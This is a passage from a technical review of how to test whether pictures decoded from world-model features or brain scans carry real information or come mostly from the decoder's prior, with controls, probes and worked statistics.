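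The strongest evidence comes from a test that doesn't use the decoder. The researchers replaced the predicted subgoals with the features of real future frames, and success rose from 38.7% to 73.3%. So the low-level planner could reach most good subgoals, and the main problem was the predicted ones. Keeping the search close to codes from recorded actions raised success to 48.7% and made the decoded subgoals sharper. Planning all subgoals once at the start, instead of revising them along the way, raised success further to 64.0%.

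The diffuse pictures were a useful warning, but we shouldn't treat them as pictures of what the model predicts. The decoder was trained on real features and on predictions from recorded actions, and the planner's subgoals were probably unlike either. A diffusion decoder might have removed the warning by drawing a sharp block from the same features.

The same caution applies to another set of pictures in *LePlanner*. Its controller revises a plan in three rounds, and the researchers decode the predicted end state after each. On TwoRooms, the predicted distance to the goal falls from 1.30 to 0.19, and the decoded agent moves towards the target. *LePlanner* concludes that the rounds improve the plan. But the controller was trained to reduce this predicted distance, so the pictures would approach the goal even if the predictor were wrong, and only the actual frames can show whether the plan works.

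### Which stage produced the hallucination

Researchers often call a plausible but false prediction a hallucination. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) note that a world model's encoder, dynamics (the predictor) and decoder can each fail independently. They trained a 350-million-parameter model on 200 simulated tasks and distinguished three kinds of hallucination.

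| Hallucination | What happens | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual | The re-encoded frame already differs from the actual one | Encode and decode a real frame without predicting anything |
| Action-marginalised | The prediction hardly depends on the action | Swap actions between examples and see whether the error rises |
| Scene-diverging | A rollout contains an implausible event, such as a ball jumping back into play in Pong | Compare a long rollout with what really happens |

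Perceptual hallucination comes from the encoder and decoder together, and the other two kinds both come from the dynamics, so the three kinds don't match the model's three parts one to one.

Their example of perceptual hallucination is a maze that the model hadn't encountered in training. The re-encoded frame showed the agent and the goal in the right places, but the walls were those of a maze from the training data. In a three-row comparison, this error would appear in the re-encoded frame. The decoder may not be at fault, because the encoder may have mapped the new maze to the features of an old one. To find out, one could freeze the encoder and train a new decoder on a wider range of mazes. If the new decoder draws the correct walls in mazes it wasn't trained on, the features already contained them.

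The distinction matters because an error in the encoder also corrupts the predictions that follow. Hansen and Wang adapted their model to ten new tasks, using 50 recordings of random actions for each. When they retrained only the dynamics, the predicted videos scored 11.3 decibels worse than repeating the last real frame. When they also retrained the encoder and decoder, the videos scored 2.7 decibels better than the repeated frame. Retraining the dynamics alone could not make up for errors in the encoder and decoder, at least as measured in pixels. Because the researchers retrained both of those parts, the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

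Hansen and Wang also propose a check that needs no real future frame. It decodes the predicted features, encodes the picture again, and measures how far the result is from the original prediction:

u = ‖ẑ − enc(D(ẑ))‖

Encoding the decoded picture again can reveal predicted features that don't match any image, such as an average of two futures. No picture can reproduce those features, so u will be large. It still can't expose invented detail, as we saw for features of real images. Across 9,000 test sequences, the rank correlation between u, adjusted for how much each scene moves, and the quality of the rollout was about −0.80. The sequences came from 200 different tasks, so part of the correlation may only reflect that some tasks are harder than others.

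A large value of u can also mean that the decoder decoded valid features badly. In either case, the decoded prediction is unreliable. A small value doesn't mean that the prediction is right, because features that place a block in the wrong position can still match an ordinary image.

### Detecting impossible predictions in the features

Researchers can also look for hallucinations without decoding anything. *MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) defines a hallucination as a predicted state that has almost no chance of following from the current state and action. It distinguishes states that no action could produce, such as an agent inside a wall, from states that a different action would have produced.

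The method trains a network only on real transitions. The network receives the features of the current frame and a noisy copy of the next frame's features, and learns to estimate the direction back to the clean features. When it receives the world model's prediction in place of the noisy copy, the length of its output indicates how far that prediction is from a state that could really follow. With DINO-WM's patch vectors, the output also indicates which patches are wrong.

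Alrasheed and colleagues found that this network scores even a predictor's correct outputs as slightly unusual, which they attribute to regression training. They therefore measure each score relative to the scores of predictions known to be correct. The finding supports the concern about decoders, since predicted features differ from real ones even when the prediction is good.

The tests used two DINO-WM models for navigation tasks, Wall and PointMaze. Given one correct and one incorrect prediction, the method gave the incorrect one a higher score 80% of the time on Wall and 69% on PointMaze. Guessing would give 50%, and a simple Gaussian model of valid states reached 65% on Wall and 63% on PointMaze. The method was better at finding wrong patches on PointMaze than on Wall, scoring 0.87 and 0.71 on a measure for which guessing gives 0.50.

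These figures measure the detection of large prediction errors, which is not quite the same as detecting impossible states. The researchers labelled a prediction a hallucination if its error was above the median, so half of the predictions were hallucinations by definition. They argue that a large error is a good proxy for an impossible state because these simulators allow only one outcome for each action. But a prediction that places an agent a little too far down a corridor would also have a large error, even though the agent could have got there with a different action.

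The method's main weakness is that it can miss an error that leads to another valid state. The researchers' version doesn't receive the action, and giving it the action didn't improve detection. A separate network that checked whether the action fitted the predicted change scored 49%, no better than guessing. Detecting such an error therefore requires comparing the prediction with the real outcome.

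The network's output can also correct a prediction by moving it towards the nearest valid state. One correction improved nearly every prediction, but reduced the error by only 6.4% on Wall and 3.0% on PointMaze. Alrasheed and colleagues explain that the method can't remove the part of an error that leads from one valid state to another. Similarly, a decoder that turns unusual features into a typical picture may make the picture look valid while most of the error in the features remains.

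## Measuring how much of a picture the decoder supplies by itself

Comparing a decoded picture with the real frame shows whether the picture is right, but not how much of it the decoder could have drawn without the features. A decoder trained on enough robot videos may get most of a frame right on its own. Neuroscientists have studied this problem most closely, because they use diffusion models to reconstruct what people see from brain scans.

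In a typical experiment, a volunteer looks at thousands of photos in an fMRI scanner, which measures activity in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. Researchers fit a regression that predicts each photo's features from the voxel readings, and an image generator turns the predicted features into a picture. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018) warned in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* that once a method includes a model of natural images, a good-looking reconstruction no longer shows that the brain region encodes all the detail in the picture.

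### Convincing pictures from shuffled brain scans

*Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues, 2024) tested two of these methods, StableDiffusionReconstruction and Brain-Diffuser. Both guide a diffusion model with features from CLIP, a network that matches images with captions. They had produced impressive pictures on the Natural Scenes Dataset, which has up to 30,000 scans per volunteer.

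The researchers largely reproduced those results, then tried the methods on Deeprecon, a dataset whose test images belong to different categories from its training images. The pictures still looked realistic but resembled the test images much less. Even when the volunteer had looked at a simple geometric shape, the methods produced a realistic picture that didn't match it. iCNN, an older method from the same laboratory, searches for an image whose features match the translated ones, and it worked on both datasets.

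Deeprecon has only about 8,000 scans per volunteer, so a shortage of data could explain part of the failure, but another test rules it out as the whole explanation. The researchers sorted the Natural Scenes images into 40 clusters, such as skiing, and trained the regression with one cluster left out at a time. For comparison, they trained it on the same number of images without excluding that cluster. Leaving a cluster out sharply reduced how often it could be identified from the translated features, frequently to 0%. These tests used one volunteer from each dataset, so they don't show how much the effect varies between people.

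The regression itself helps to explain the failure. Its output is always a weighted sum of the training features:

ẑ = m₁z₁ + m₂z₂ + … + m_N z_N

If the training features form a few tight clusters, the outputs tend to stay near them. Shirakawa and colleagues call this output dimension collapse. In their simulations, training on more varied clusters solved the problem, while adding more examples from the same clusters did not. The number of clusters needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of feature dimensions.

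They also checked whether the translated features could be used to identify the test photo among the 8,859 training photos. With CLIP features, accuracy was nearly 0%. This test is hard because a weighted sum of training features will resemble some training photos. It isn't impossible, since some layers of VGG19, the image classifier that iCNN uses, gave moderate accuracy.

Takagi and Nishimoto, who developed StableDiffusionReconstruction, generated five pictures for each test image and published the one most similar to it. Shirakawa and colleagues repeated this procedure after shuffling each voxel's readings across the test images, which destroyed the link between the scans and the images, and still obtained convincing pictures.

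They show examples without reporting how often this happened, but a rough calculation suggests that successes would be easy to find. If each picture falls at random into one of 40 equally common kinds, the chance that at least one of five is of the right kind is

1 − (39/40)⁵ ≈ 12%

With 1,000 test images, that would give about 120 apparent successes to choose from.

### Floor, ceiling and bottleneck

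A score means little unless we know what the same method would score with no brain data and with perfect data. Mayo, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured both in *BrainBits*. To find the floor, they replaced the scans with random numbers, then trained and ran the method as usual. To find the ceiling, they gave the image generator the true features of each test image instead of features translated from a scan.

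They also measured how much of the scan the method needed. They trained a linear layer to compress about 14,000 voxel readings into a few numbers, and the rest of the method used only those numbers. The table gives their results for Brain-Diffuser. DreamSim is a similarity score based on human judgements of images.

| Metric | Floor | Ceiling | Share of the full method's score kept with 50 numbers |
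|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 0.15 | 0.75 | 75% |
| CLIP similarity | 0.48 | 0.88 | 95% |
| SSIM | 0.15 | 0.30 | 100% |
| Pixel correlation | 0.05 | 0.70 | 89% |

A score can look better or worse than it is without the floor and ceiling for comparison. A CLIP similarity of 0.60 is only 30% of the way from floor to ceiling, while an SSIM of 0.25 is two thirds of the way.

The percentages in the last column make small bottlenecks look better than they are, because they are measured from zero instead of from the floor, the score for random numbers. If the full method had a CLIP similarity of 0.80, a bottleneck of 50 numbers would score 0.76, or 95% of that, but random numbers would score 0.48, or 60%. The 50 numbers would therefore keep 88% of the full method's gain over random numbers.

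Even the 50 numbers were partly redundant. About 16 independent directions accounted for 95% of their variation, compared with 2,257 for the original scans. Very small bottlenecks were enough to recover brightness and contrast, but identifying the main object took larger ones.

Mayo and colleagues conclude that the generator's prior supplies many of the details. A small bottleneck alone doesn't prove this, because voxels carry overlapping information and 50 well-chosen numbers can describe a lot. Their test of a method for reconstructing language gives clearer evidence. A volunteer had listened to someone talk about moving to a new neighbourhood and going to college. With a bottleneck of one number, the method produced a fluent passage about someone being sick in a bathroom, so the fluency must have come from the language model.

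### Scores that the category alone can earn

Many studies use pairwise identification, which asks whether a reconstruction is closer to the true image or to another test image. Guessing gives 50%. If a method always gets the category right but nothing else, and the test images fall equally into k categories, its accuracy is

(1/k) · 0.5 + (1 − 1/k) · 1

This is 75% for two categories and 95% for ten. A method that draws a typical dog whenever the volunteer sees a dog could therefore score 95%.

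To measure how much of a picture the decoder supplies by itself, Zhang, Liang and Zhou (2026), in *Seeing Without Seeing*, a review of attempts to reconstruct imagined pictures, propose running the trained method on the wrong brain scan, scoring the result against the original target, and subtracting that score from the right scan's score. They propose doing this twice, once with a scan for any other image and once with a scan for another image in the target's category.

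With ten categories, the method that recovers only the category scores 95% when given the right scan. A scan from another category lowers the score by 50 percentage points to 45%, slightly below chance, because the picture now resembles some of the wrong candidates. Another scan from the same category still gives 95%, and this zero difference shows that the method uses nothing beyond the category. Even a positive difference within a category wouldn't show that every visible detail came from the scan. The review presents the measure as a proposal that still needs validation.

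Such controls are still rare in published work. The review checked ten studies against a list of ten reporting items, and no study reported every applicable item in a form readers could check. One study fully reported a control without the true signal, and five partly reported one. None reported feeding the true features to the generator or analysing how much the training and test images overlapped. The checklist measures what a study reported, not how good it was, and several of the studies predate these concerns.

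The review also contains good evidence that some reconstructions depend on the scan. Five hundred raters chose between two reconstructions made by the same method, one from the right scan and one from a different scan. The same generator produced both pictures, so raters couldn't identify the right one by realism alone. For images that the volunteers had seen, raters chose correctly 80% of the time with Brain-Diffuser and 50% of the time, which is chance, with Takagi and Nishimoto's method.

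Brain-Diffuser reached 88% on complex scenes and 72% on simple shapes, while iCNN reached 73% and 76%. This fits the earlier finding that diffusion methods do worse on geometric shapes, but 72% is well above chance. Because the wrong scans could come from dissimilar images, the test doesn't show how much detail beyond the general content was right.

Newer methods can identify images very accurately. In *Beyond Hierarchical Alignment*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) picked the right image out of 200 in 87% of cases, using EEG recordings of electrical activity at the scalp. For people whose data the method hadn't trained on, the figure was 22.5%, compared with 0.5% by chance. But these tests compare features directly, without reconstructing a picture. Li and colleagues train separate networks for reconstruction because features adapted to make identification easier may no longer suit the image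 generator. Accurate identification from features is therefore little evidence that the details of a reconstructed picture are correct.

*AVID* (2026) is a dataset of brain scans for decoding mental images prompted by sound. To test the reconstructed pictures, the researchers repeated the reconstruction with 50 random pairings of scans and targets. The correct pairing scored better than all 50 on every metric, but by a larger margin on measures of meaning than on pixel correlation and SSIM. The pictures therefore depend on the scans, though the evidence is stronger for their content than for their exact appearance. The researchers also decoded colour and position directly from the scans, without using the image generator.

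### Why realism is weak evidence

Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, express the problem as a likelihood ratio. Let T mean that the picture carries information from the brain activity, beyond what the prior or the category supplies, and let C mean that it passes some test. By Bayes' theorem,

odds of T after the test = odds of T before × P(C | T) / P(C | not T)

If the test is whether the picture looks realistic, a genuine reconstruction might pass 95% of the time and a spurious one 90%, because the diffusion model makes both look good. The genuine one is then only about 1.06 times as likely to pass. If the test is to pick the true image out of 100, a genuine reconstruction might pass 90% of the time and a spurious one 1%, making the genuine one 90 times as likely to pass.

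Take a starting probability of 20%, or odds of 0.25:

| Observation | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The picture looks realistic | 0.95 / 0.90 ≈ 1.06 | 0.26 | 21% |
| It identifies the right image out of 100 | 0.90 / 0.01 = 90 | 22.5 | 96% |
| It identifies the right image, but 10 of the 100 share its category | 0.90 / 0.10 = 9 | 2.25 | 69% |
| It identifies the wrong image out of 100 | 0.10 / 0.99 ≈ 0.10 | 0.025 | 2.5% |

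The third row assumes that a spurious picture gets the category right and any other details right only by luck. The ratio reaches 90 only if all 100 candidates are so similar that knowing the category doesn't help pick the right one. The probabilities are illustrative, so the ratio for a real decoder has to be measured with a control experiment.

A gallery of realistic pictures adds little evidence. Ten independent pictures with a ratio of 1.06 each would multiply the odds by about 1.7, and pictures from the same decoder aren't independent. Increasing the resolution doesn't help either, because all the picture's information about the brain activity comes from the scan, and later processing can't add to it.

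A harder test can also make genuine reconstructions fail more often. If a genuine but blurry reconstruction identified its target only 30% of the time, the ratio would still be 30. But a test that nothing passes would be useless.

Choosing the best results weakens the evidence further. If a spurious picture passes a test with probability γ, the best of m independent attempts passes with probability

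1 − (1 − γ)ᵐ

For γ = 2% and 20 attempts, this is 33%. In Kamitani and Shirakawa's example, the ratio falls from 0.9/0.02 = 45 to 0.9/0.33 = 2.7. The attempts can be different random seeds, volunteers, test images or metrics.

In *Advancing credibility and transparency in brain-to-image reconstruction research* (2025), Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues found signs of several such choices in a 2024 study of imagined pictures by Koide-Majima, Nishimoto and Majima. The study's main figures showed results from only one volunteer. When Shirakawa's team ran the released code on images missing from the paper, the results were worse, and repeated runs didn't consistently match the quality of the published examples. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the published examples were selected from multiple runs.

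They also found that the study measured success with the same features that its method optimised. To show the effect, they reconstructed images using only decoded CLIP features. The pictures looked very different from their targets, and pairwise identification was near chance when measured by pixel correlation, but it was about 75% when measured with CLIP.

Much of this criticism comes from one group of researchers, as Kamitani and Shirakawa acknowledge. *BrainBits*, from a different group, supports their main concern.

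### Running the controls on world-model features

Each of these controls has a counterpart for a world model. The table below describes the procedures for a robot pushing a block. The last column gives the result that would count against a claim based on the picture.

| Control | Procedure | Result that counts against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroed features | Replace all features with zeros and decode | The picture scores almost as well as before |
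| Shuffled features | Decode the features of another frame and score the picture against the original frame | The score hardly falls |
| Random encoder | Train the same kind of decoder on features from an untrained encoder | The block is just as accurate |
| Bottleneck curve | Compress the features to 1, 2, 5, 10 and 50 numbers, training a decoder for each | The block is equally sharp at every size, but its position doesn't get more accurate |
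| Held-out object types | Remove all mugs from the decoder's training frames, then decode frames with mugs | The decoder draws mugs as familiar objects |
| Close alternatives | Ask a judge to match the picture to one of 100 frames that differ only in the block's position | The judge is right about 1% of the time |
| Fixed examples | Choose the frames, seeds and number of samples before decoding | Typical pictures are much worse than the published ones |

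Zeroing the features works best if the decoder was trained with some zeroed features, as RoboJEPA's was in 10% of examples. Its output for zeros then shows what it produces from its prior alone. A decoder trained without zeros may produce nonsense when given them, which would make the floor too low. *BrainBits* avoids this by training a separate decoder on random numbers. If that decoder is a regression model trained with squared error, its output should be close to the mean image.

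The natural ceiling for a decoded prediction is the score of the re-encoded frame, and the floor is the score of the mean image. How far a prediction gets from floor to ceiling depends on the scale. As a rough illustration, *LePlanner* reports 23 decibels for the mean Push-T image, while Caselli and colleagues report 33.1 for predictions and 36.9 for re-encoded frames. Combining these figures puts the predictions 72% of the way to the ceiling in decibels but 94% of the way in squared error. A single percentage can therefore mislead, and the error in the block's position is easier to interpret.

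Shuffling should keep each frame's features together. Shirakawa and colleagues shuffled every voxel separately, which creates combinations that may never occur in a real brain. Shuffling a world model's features this way could make the decoder fail simply because the input is abnormal. Features from another real frame are a valid input, and the decoded picture should show that other frame. For a clip decoder, the whole sequence of features should be swapped.

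The choice of replacement frame matters as much. Swapping in features from another room tests whether the decoder uses the scene at all. Swapping in features from a frame of the same table, with the arm in the same pose but the block elsewhere, tests whether it uses the block's position. If only the first swap lowers the score, the features may determine little in the picture beyond the room.

With a grid of features, it is also possible to replace only the block's patches with patches from an empty part of the table. If the block still appears in the picture, the decoder may have invented it. But neighbouring patches may also contain the block's position, so the test should be repeated with a larger area. *Neurons++* (2026) does something similar with brain data, weakening or strengthening the signal from selected brain regions to see how the reconstruction changes.

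If a random encoder also yields an accurate picture of the block, the picture is no evidence that *training* taught the encoder about blocks. The block may still have come from the encoder's features rather than the decoder, because random networks retain much of their input, as in the RCDM comparison.

Whether an early plateau in a bottleneck curve is a problem for a world model depends on the scene. Mayo and colleagues regard such a plateau as a weakness in brain decoding because they want reconstruction methods to use more of the brain signal. But if accuracy on Push-T stops improving at five or ten numbers, those numbers may contain everything the decoder needs. In a cluttered kitchen, the same plateau would be a warning, because five numbers can't specify the positions of dozens of objects. Even on Push-T, a linear compression may need more than five numbers if the features encode positions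 or angles nonlinearly.

One test is to leave an object type, such as mugs, out of the decoder's training data. If the decoder still draws a recognisable mug, the shape must have come largely from the features. Failure is less informative, because the features may contain the mug's shape even if the decoder can't draw it. The test also doesn't work with ordinary mugs if the decoder started from Cosmos or Stable Diffusion, which almost certainly trained on pictures of them. A newly made object with an unusual shape would work better.

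For a decoded prediction, the close alternatives should include the starting frame and the outcomes of other actions. Otherwise, a predictor that leaves the block in place could score well whenever the block moves only slightly. The spacing between candidates should match the precision claimed. On Push-T, where the block may be up to 20 pixels from its goal, distinguishing positions 10 pixels apart would be useful, but a spacing of 100 pixels would make the test too easy. The judge can be a person or a separate object tracker, but not the world model's own encoder, because that would repeat the circular test with CLIP.

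A fixed rule for choosing examples could be to decode the last frame of every tenth test episode with the same seed. *MIRAGE*, a method for reconstructing seen and imagined pictures, shows its best, median and worst results, ranked by score. The median shows ordinary performance much better than the best does. If researchers choose the best of five samples, they have to do the same in every control, since a single shuffled sample would make the floor look too low.

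### Why the decoder's share may be smaller in world models

World models will probably do better in these tests than brain scans. Brain data are noisy, and researchers often average several scans of the same image before reconstructing it. A world model's encoder produces exactly the same features each time it processes a frame, and researchers can encode as many frames as they like. Assran and colleagues trained their decoder on about 154 million frames, counting repeats, compared with at most 30,000 scans per volunteer in the Natural Scenes Dataset.

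Re-encoded frames also avoid the regression that caused much of the trouble, because the decoder receives the encoder's actual features instead of estimates from noisy measurements. Shirakawa and colleagues recovered images reasonably well from features as deep as the 11th of VGG19's 19 layers without a model of natural images. With a generator trained on natural images, they reached the 15th layer, though the generator's prior may have supplied some of the additional detail.

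*LePlanner*'s TwoRooms decoder left only 0.3% of the pixel variation unexplained, so almost everything that changed from frame to frame must have come from the features. This comes close to showing that the decoder's share can be tiny. The result on Push-T was much weaker, so we can't assume the same for other simulations, even simple ones.

The argument is weaker for decoded predictions. A predictor, like the regression from brain scans, estimates features after training on a limited set of examples. When a robot meets an unfamiliar object, the estimate may drift towards the features of an object common in the training data, and the decoder will draw that object convincingly. Even noise-free features lack the details that the encoder discarded.

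Swapping features between frames of the same scene, and testing whether the original frame can be identified among close alternatives, would show how much of the picture the decoder supplies, without any retraining. For re-encoded frames, the block should move to its position in the replacement frame, and identification of the original should fall from, say, 90% to near zero. Researchers can then repeat the swap with features predicted for two different action sequences. If identification is accurate for re-encoded frames but poor for predictions even before the swap, the decoder can draw the block's position and the problem is probably the prediction.

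The test has to treat each part of the picture separately. Exchanging two frames of the same table can show that the block's position comes from the features, but not where the wood grain comes from, because the grain is the same in both. Testing the grain requires two frames with different tables and the block in the same place.

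## Missing detail, unused detail and checks that do not rely on pictures

A blurry or missing object in a decoded picture also doesn't prove that the features don't contain it, as *LePlanner*'s blurry Push-T pictures showed. A detail can be missing because the decoder never learned to draw it, or because the researchers didn't give the decoder the features that hold it. Even if the features contain a detail, the predictor or planner may not use it, and checking whether it does requires tests that don't rely on pictures.

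### Small objects count for little in pixel error

A grey mug of 20 × 20 pixels covers 0.8% of a 224 × 224 image. If the mug differs from the table by 25 of 255 brightness levels, leaving it out adds as much squared error as drawing every pixel in the image about 2.2 levels too dark. A decoder trained on pixel error therefore reduces its error as much by correcting that slight darkness as by drawing the mug, and a small or briefly trained decoder may never learn to draw the mug.

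*Dreaming* (2020), a paper on learning control without reconstructing images, calls this problem object vanishing. The paper discusses it in Dreamer, a world model whose encoder learns from the pixel error, so the features themselves can lose a small object. If the encoder is frozen, the weak training signal affects only the decoder, and the features may still contain the mug. Retraining the decoder with more weight on the mug's pixels would help tell the two cases apart.

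*IntPhys 2* (2025), a benchmark of physically possible and impossible videos, describes a Cosmos reconstruction in which a small ball disappeared after a few frames, while it was still visible in the original video. The researchers suspect that the tokenizer lost the ball because it was so small, but they call this speculative. A probe trained to find the ball from the tokens could help test this explanation.

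### Layers and tokens that the decoder doesn't receive

The choice of layer can also make a detail seem absent. Lei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Super-Resolution in the Right Latent Space*, trained a small decoder on each of the 24 layers of DINOv3-L, an image encoder. Reconstructions from the first layer scored 40.95 decibels and those from the last scored 28.09, which correspond to typical errors of about 2 and 10 brightness levels. Over the same layers, a linear probe's accuracy at classifying photos rose from 6.5% to 83.6%.

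The later layers compute everything from the first layer's output, so that output must already contain the information about the object's class, in a form that a linear probe can't read. Someone who probed only the first layer might therefore wrongly conclude that it held almost nothing about the class. Someone might also wrongly conclude that the encoder never registered fine texture if they decoded only the last layer.

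Lei and colleagues deliberately overfitted each decoder to a few images, so the reconstruction scores measure how easily a network can fit those images from each layer, not how well it would reconstruct new ones. Texture that survives only in an early layer can't affect a planner that compares features from a later one.

Many decoders also ignore part of the chosen layer's output. Some versions of DINOv2 and DINOv3 output four register tokens, which are vectors that don't belong to any image patch. *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details* (Drexlin, Hense and Dippel, 2026) compares decoders trained with and without these tokens on the same frozen encoders. Adding the registers reduced the squared pixel error on ImageNet by about 3%. In a separate comparison on 5,000 photos, the reduction was 8.5%, and 43% of it came from a more accurate average colour. Swapping in registers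 from a recoloured copy of the photo, while keeping the patch vectors fixed, shifted the decoded picture's average colour towards the copy's.

If a patch-only decoder gets the lighting slightly wrong, the encoder may still have recorded it correctly, and the patches themselves may even contain the missing information. Drexlin and colleagues trained another network to estimate the registers from the patches, then decoded 50,000 generated sets of patches with and without these estimates. The estimates improved the FID from 1.82 to 1.64. They couldn't add any information about a particular image that wasn't in its patches, so the improvement suggests that the patch-only decoder had left some of that information unused. The evidence is indirect, because FID doesn't check whether each picture has the right lighting.

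### Comparing encoders by their reconstructions

If decoders can miss so much, a single reconstruction is weak evidence of how much an encoder retains. Comparing two encoders is more informative, as long as their decoders have the same design and training. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for SigLIP and SigLIP 2, which have the same architecture and output the same number of values at each resolution. SigLIP learned only to match images with captions, while SigLIP 2 also learned to write captions, predict hidden parts of images and match its own features across different views.

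For each encoder, the researchers trained a decoder on 115,000 photos to minimize squared pixel error. They used two other networks to measure how similar each reconstruction was to its original. SigLIP 2's reconstructions scored higher at all four resolutions, and the researchers conclude that training on image-based tasks preserves more image information.

The result supports only the claim that this decoder recovers more from SigLIP 2. SigLIP 2's features may hold more information, or the information may be easier to decode. Repeating the comparison with larger decoders would help distinguish these explanations, because a difference due to ease of decoding should shrink. The scores also measure similarity in content more than exact appearance, and one of the two scoring networks was a SigLIP 2 model. The other, a CLIP model, gave the same ranking.

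### Distractors that disappear or move

When an object is missing from a decoded picture, the case that the features lack it is stronger if a probe can't find it either. *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (Hegde, Popov and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Its model, which predicts both future features and robot actions, is called LeWAM but is a different system from Fu and colleagues' LeWAM. The researchers added moving objects that had no effect on the task: a dot and a sliding bar in Push-T, and two wobbling grey boxes in Lift, where a robot arm picks up an object. They trained the model, froze it, then trained a convolutional decoder on its features.

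In the decoded predictions for Push-T, the block was in the right place but its angle was blurry, and the distractors were almost completely missing. In Lift, the boxes were missing or in the wrong place.

A linear probe on LeWAM's features explained 81% of the variation in the task's state on Push-T and 42% on Lift, but none of the variation in the distractors' positions. The same kind of probe explained 79% and 86% of the distractor variation in a comparison model whose features came from an image-reconstruction network, so a linear probe can read these positions from some features. Together, the probe results and the pictures are good evidence that LeWAM's features largely omit the distractors' positions.

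This is also why it is reasonable to attribute the misplaced boxes to the decoder. If the features don't contain a box's position, the decoder has to get it from somewhere else, and every Lift scene in the data contained two boxes. Hegde and colleagues accordingly call the misplaced boxes hallucinations by the decoder. If the boxes stay near similar spots in every recording, a decoder that draws the average image would produce fairly solid boxes there. The dot on Push-T travels along a curve, so averaging would mostly erase it.

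The case isn't complete, because a linear probe can miss positions that the features encode nonlinearly. A more direct test would be to remove the boxes from a real Lift scene, encode the frame and decode it. If the boxes still appear, the decoder is supplying them.

### What a failed probe can't rule out

*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) shows that a linear probe can badly underestimate the information in its input. Zhang probed IRIS and DIAMOND, two world models trained on Atari games, for the position of the ball in Breakout. A linear probe on the raw pixels had an R² of −1.31 for the ball's horizontal position, which is worse than always guessing the average. A linear probe on the output of IRIS's image encoder reached 0.83, even though the encoder gets all its information from the pixels. In one layer of DIAMOND, a linear probe scored −0.27 and a small non-linear network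 scored 0.91.

If a linear probe can't find a detail, researchers should try a non-linear one before concluding that the detail is missing. A more powerful probe can memorise its training examples, so they should test it on whole episodes that it hasn't trained on. They should also train a control probe on shuffled labels, which should do no better than guessing. If the real probe succeeds and the control fails, the features contain information that predicts the detail, though that information may only be correlated with it. For example, a probe could predict a cup's colour from the kitchen if each kitchen has cups of only one colour.

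Liu, who objects to generative decoders, uses a probe without labels. It assigns each feature vector from V-JEPA 2 to the nearest of eight learned codes, then tests whether different kinds of action produce different mixtures of codes. The mixtures differed in all three comparisons, but the codes carried only 0.04 to 0.12 bits about the kind of action, out of a possible 3 bits per code. The method can't draw a plausible object that isn't there, but it shows only that the features differ between groups of videos, and the difference could come from the background instead of the action.

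### Why decodable details may go unused

A probe can rescale the features in whatever way helps it, but a planner that measures distance can't. Suppose the features consist of the arm's position and the block's position multiplied by 0.01. A linear probe can recover both perfectly. The planner's squared distance to the goal is

(arm error)² + 0.0001 · (block error)²

so an arm that is 1 centimetre off counts as much as a block that is 1 metre off. The planner will put the arm in the right place and almost ignore the block, although the decoder could draw the block perfectly.

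The opposite case is possible too. If the features are a rotation Q of the true state s, then

‖Qs − Qs_goal‖ = ‖s − s_goal‖

and the planner ranks outcomes exactly as it would using the true state. In the experiments of *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026), control became steadily cheaper as the features came closer to a linear match with the state. Probe scores can therefore predict planning performance when the features also preserve distances. LeJEPA has no predictor, though, so these results concern only the encoder's contribution.

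The predictor can also fail to use information that the encoder provides. *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) used simple rendered videos in which a box closes over a ball and moves away. A linear probe on V-JEPA 2's encoder features for the closed box could tell whether the ball was inside with 91% to 100% accuracy for the next 3.5 seconds. The predictor then computed features for the region where the box opens. The encoder's probe found the ball in this output in 2% of scenes after about half a second and in none after longer delays.

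But a new probe, trained on the predictor's own output, could distinguish scenes with a ball in the box from the control scenes at least 99% of the time in the main model. The output therefore still contained some information about the ball, though not in the form that the encoder uses for a visible ball. A decoder trained on encoder features would probably draw an empty box. That picture would miss the remaining information, but it would correctly show that the prediction doesn't resemble the features of a box with a ball in it. A planner that compares the prediction with such features would miss the information too.

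Xie and Alanwar then trained only the predictor for 3,000 steps on similar scenes. Its output matched a box with a ball in every test scene, up from at most 17%, so the encoder had already supplied the information the predictor needed. These tests used the predictor from V-JEPA 2's original training, not the action-conditioned one used for robot planning.

### Reading physical state instead of pixels

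A decoder can also output the quantities that matter, such as the block's position and angle, instead of an image. Cheung and He (2026), in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, use one to test LeWorldModel. They train a small network D to compute the simulator's state from the features of real frames, freeze it, and apply it to both real and predicted features on new episodes. Let s be the true next state, z the features of the real next frame and ẑ the predicted features. The protocol gives three errors:

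representation error = d(D(z), s)

prediction error = d(D(ẑ), s)

excess error = prediction error − representation error

Here d is the squared error in each component of the state, divided by that component's variance and averaged. An error of 1 is therefore about what one would get by always guessing the average state. The baseline results for the three tasks were very different:

| Task | Representation error | Prediction error | Excess error | Excess as share of prediction error |
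|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 0.00260 | 0.00334 | 0.00074 | 22% |
| TwoRooms | 0.00003 | 0.01017 | 0.01014 | 99.7% |
| Cube | 0.24421 | 0.24492 | 0.00071 | 0.3% |

Nearly all of the error on TwoRooms comes from the predictor, but on Cube nearly all of it is already present when the decoder works from real frames, so the test is a poor measure of the predictor there. Measuring only the prediction error would not have shown this difference.

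The protocol has the same logic as the three-row comparison of pictures, but it reports errors in the quantities that define success, so unchanged pixels can't dilute the error from a misplaced block. The decoder can still output a typical position when the features don't determine the actual one.

A perfect predictor has an excess error of zero, however poor the decoder is. But an excess error of zero doesn't prove that the predictor is perfect, because errors can cancel. For example, if the decoder shifts the block 2 pixels left and the predictor shifts it 2 pixels right, the prediction error is zero and the excess error is negative. Also reporting the distance between D(ẑ) and D(z) would reveal the predictor's error.

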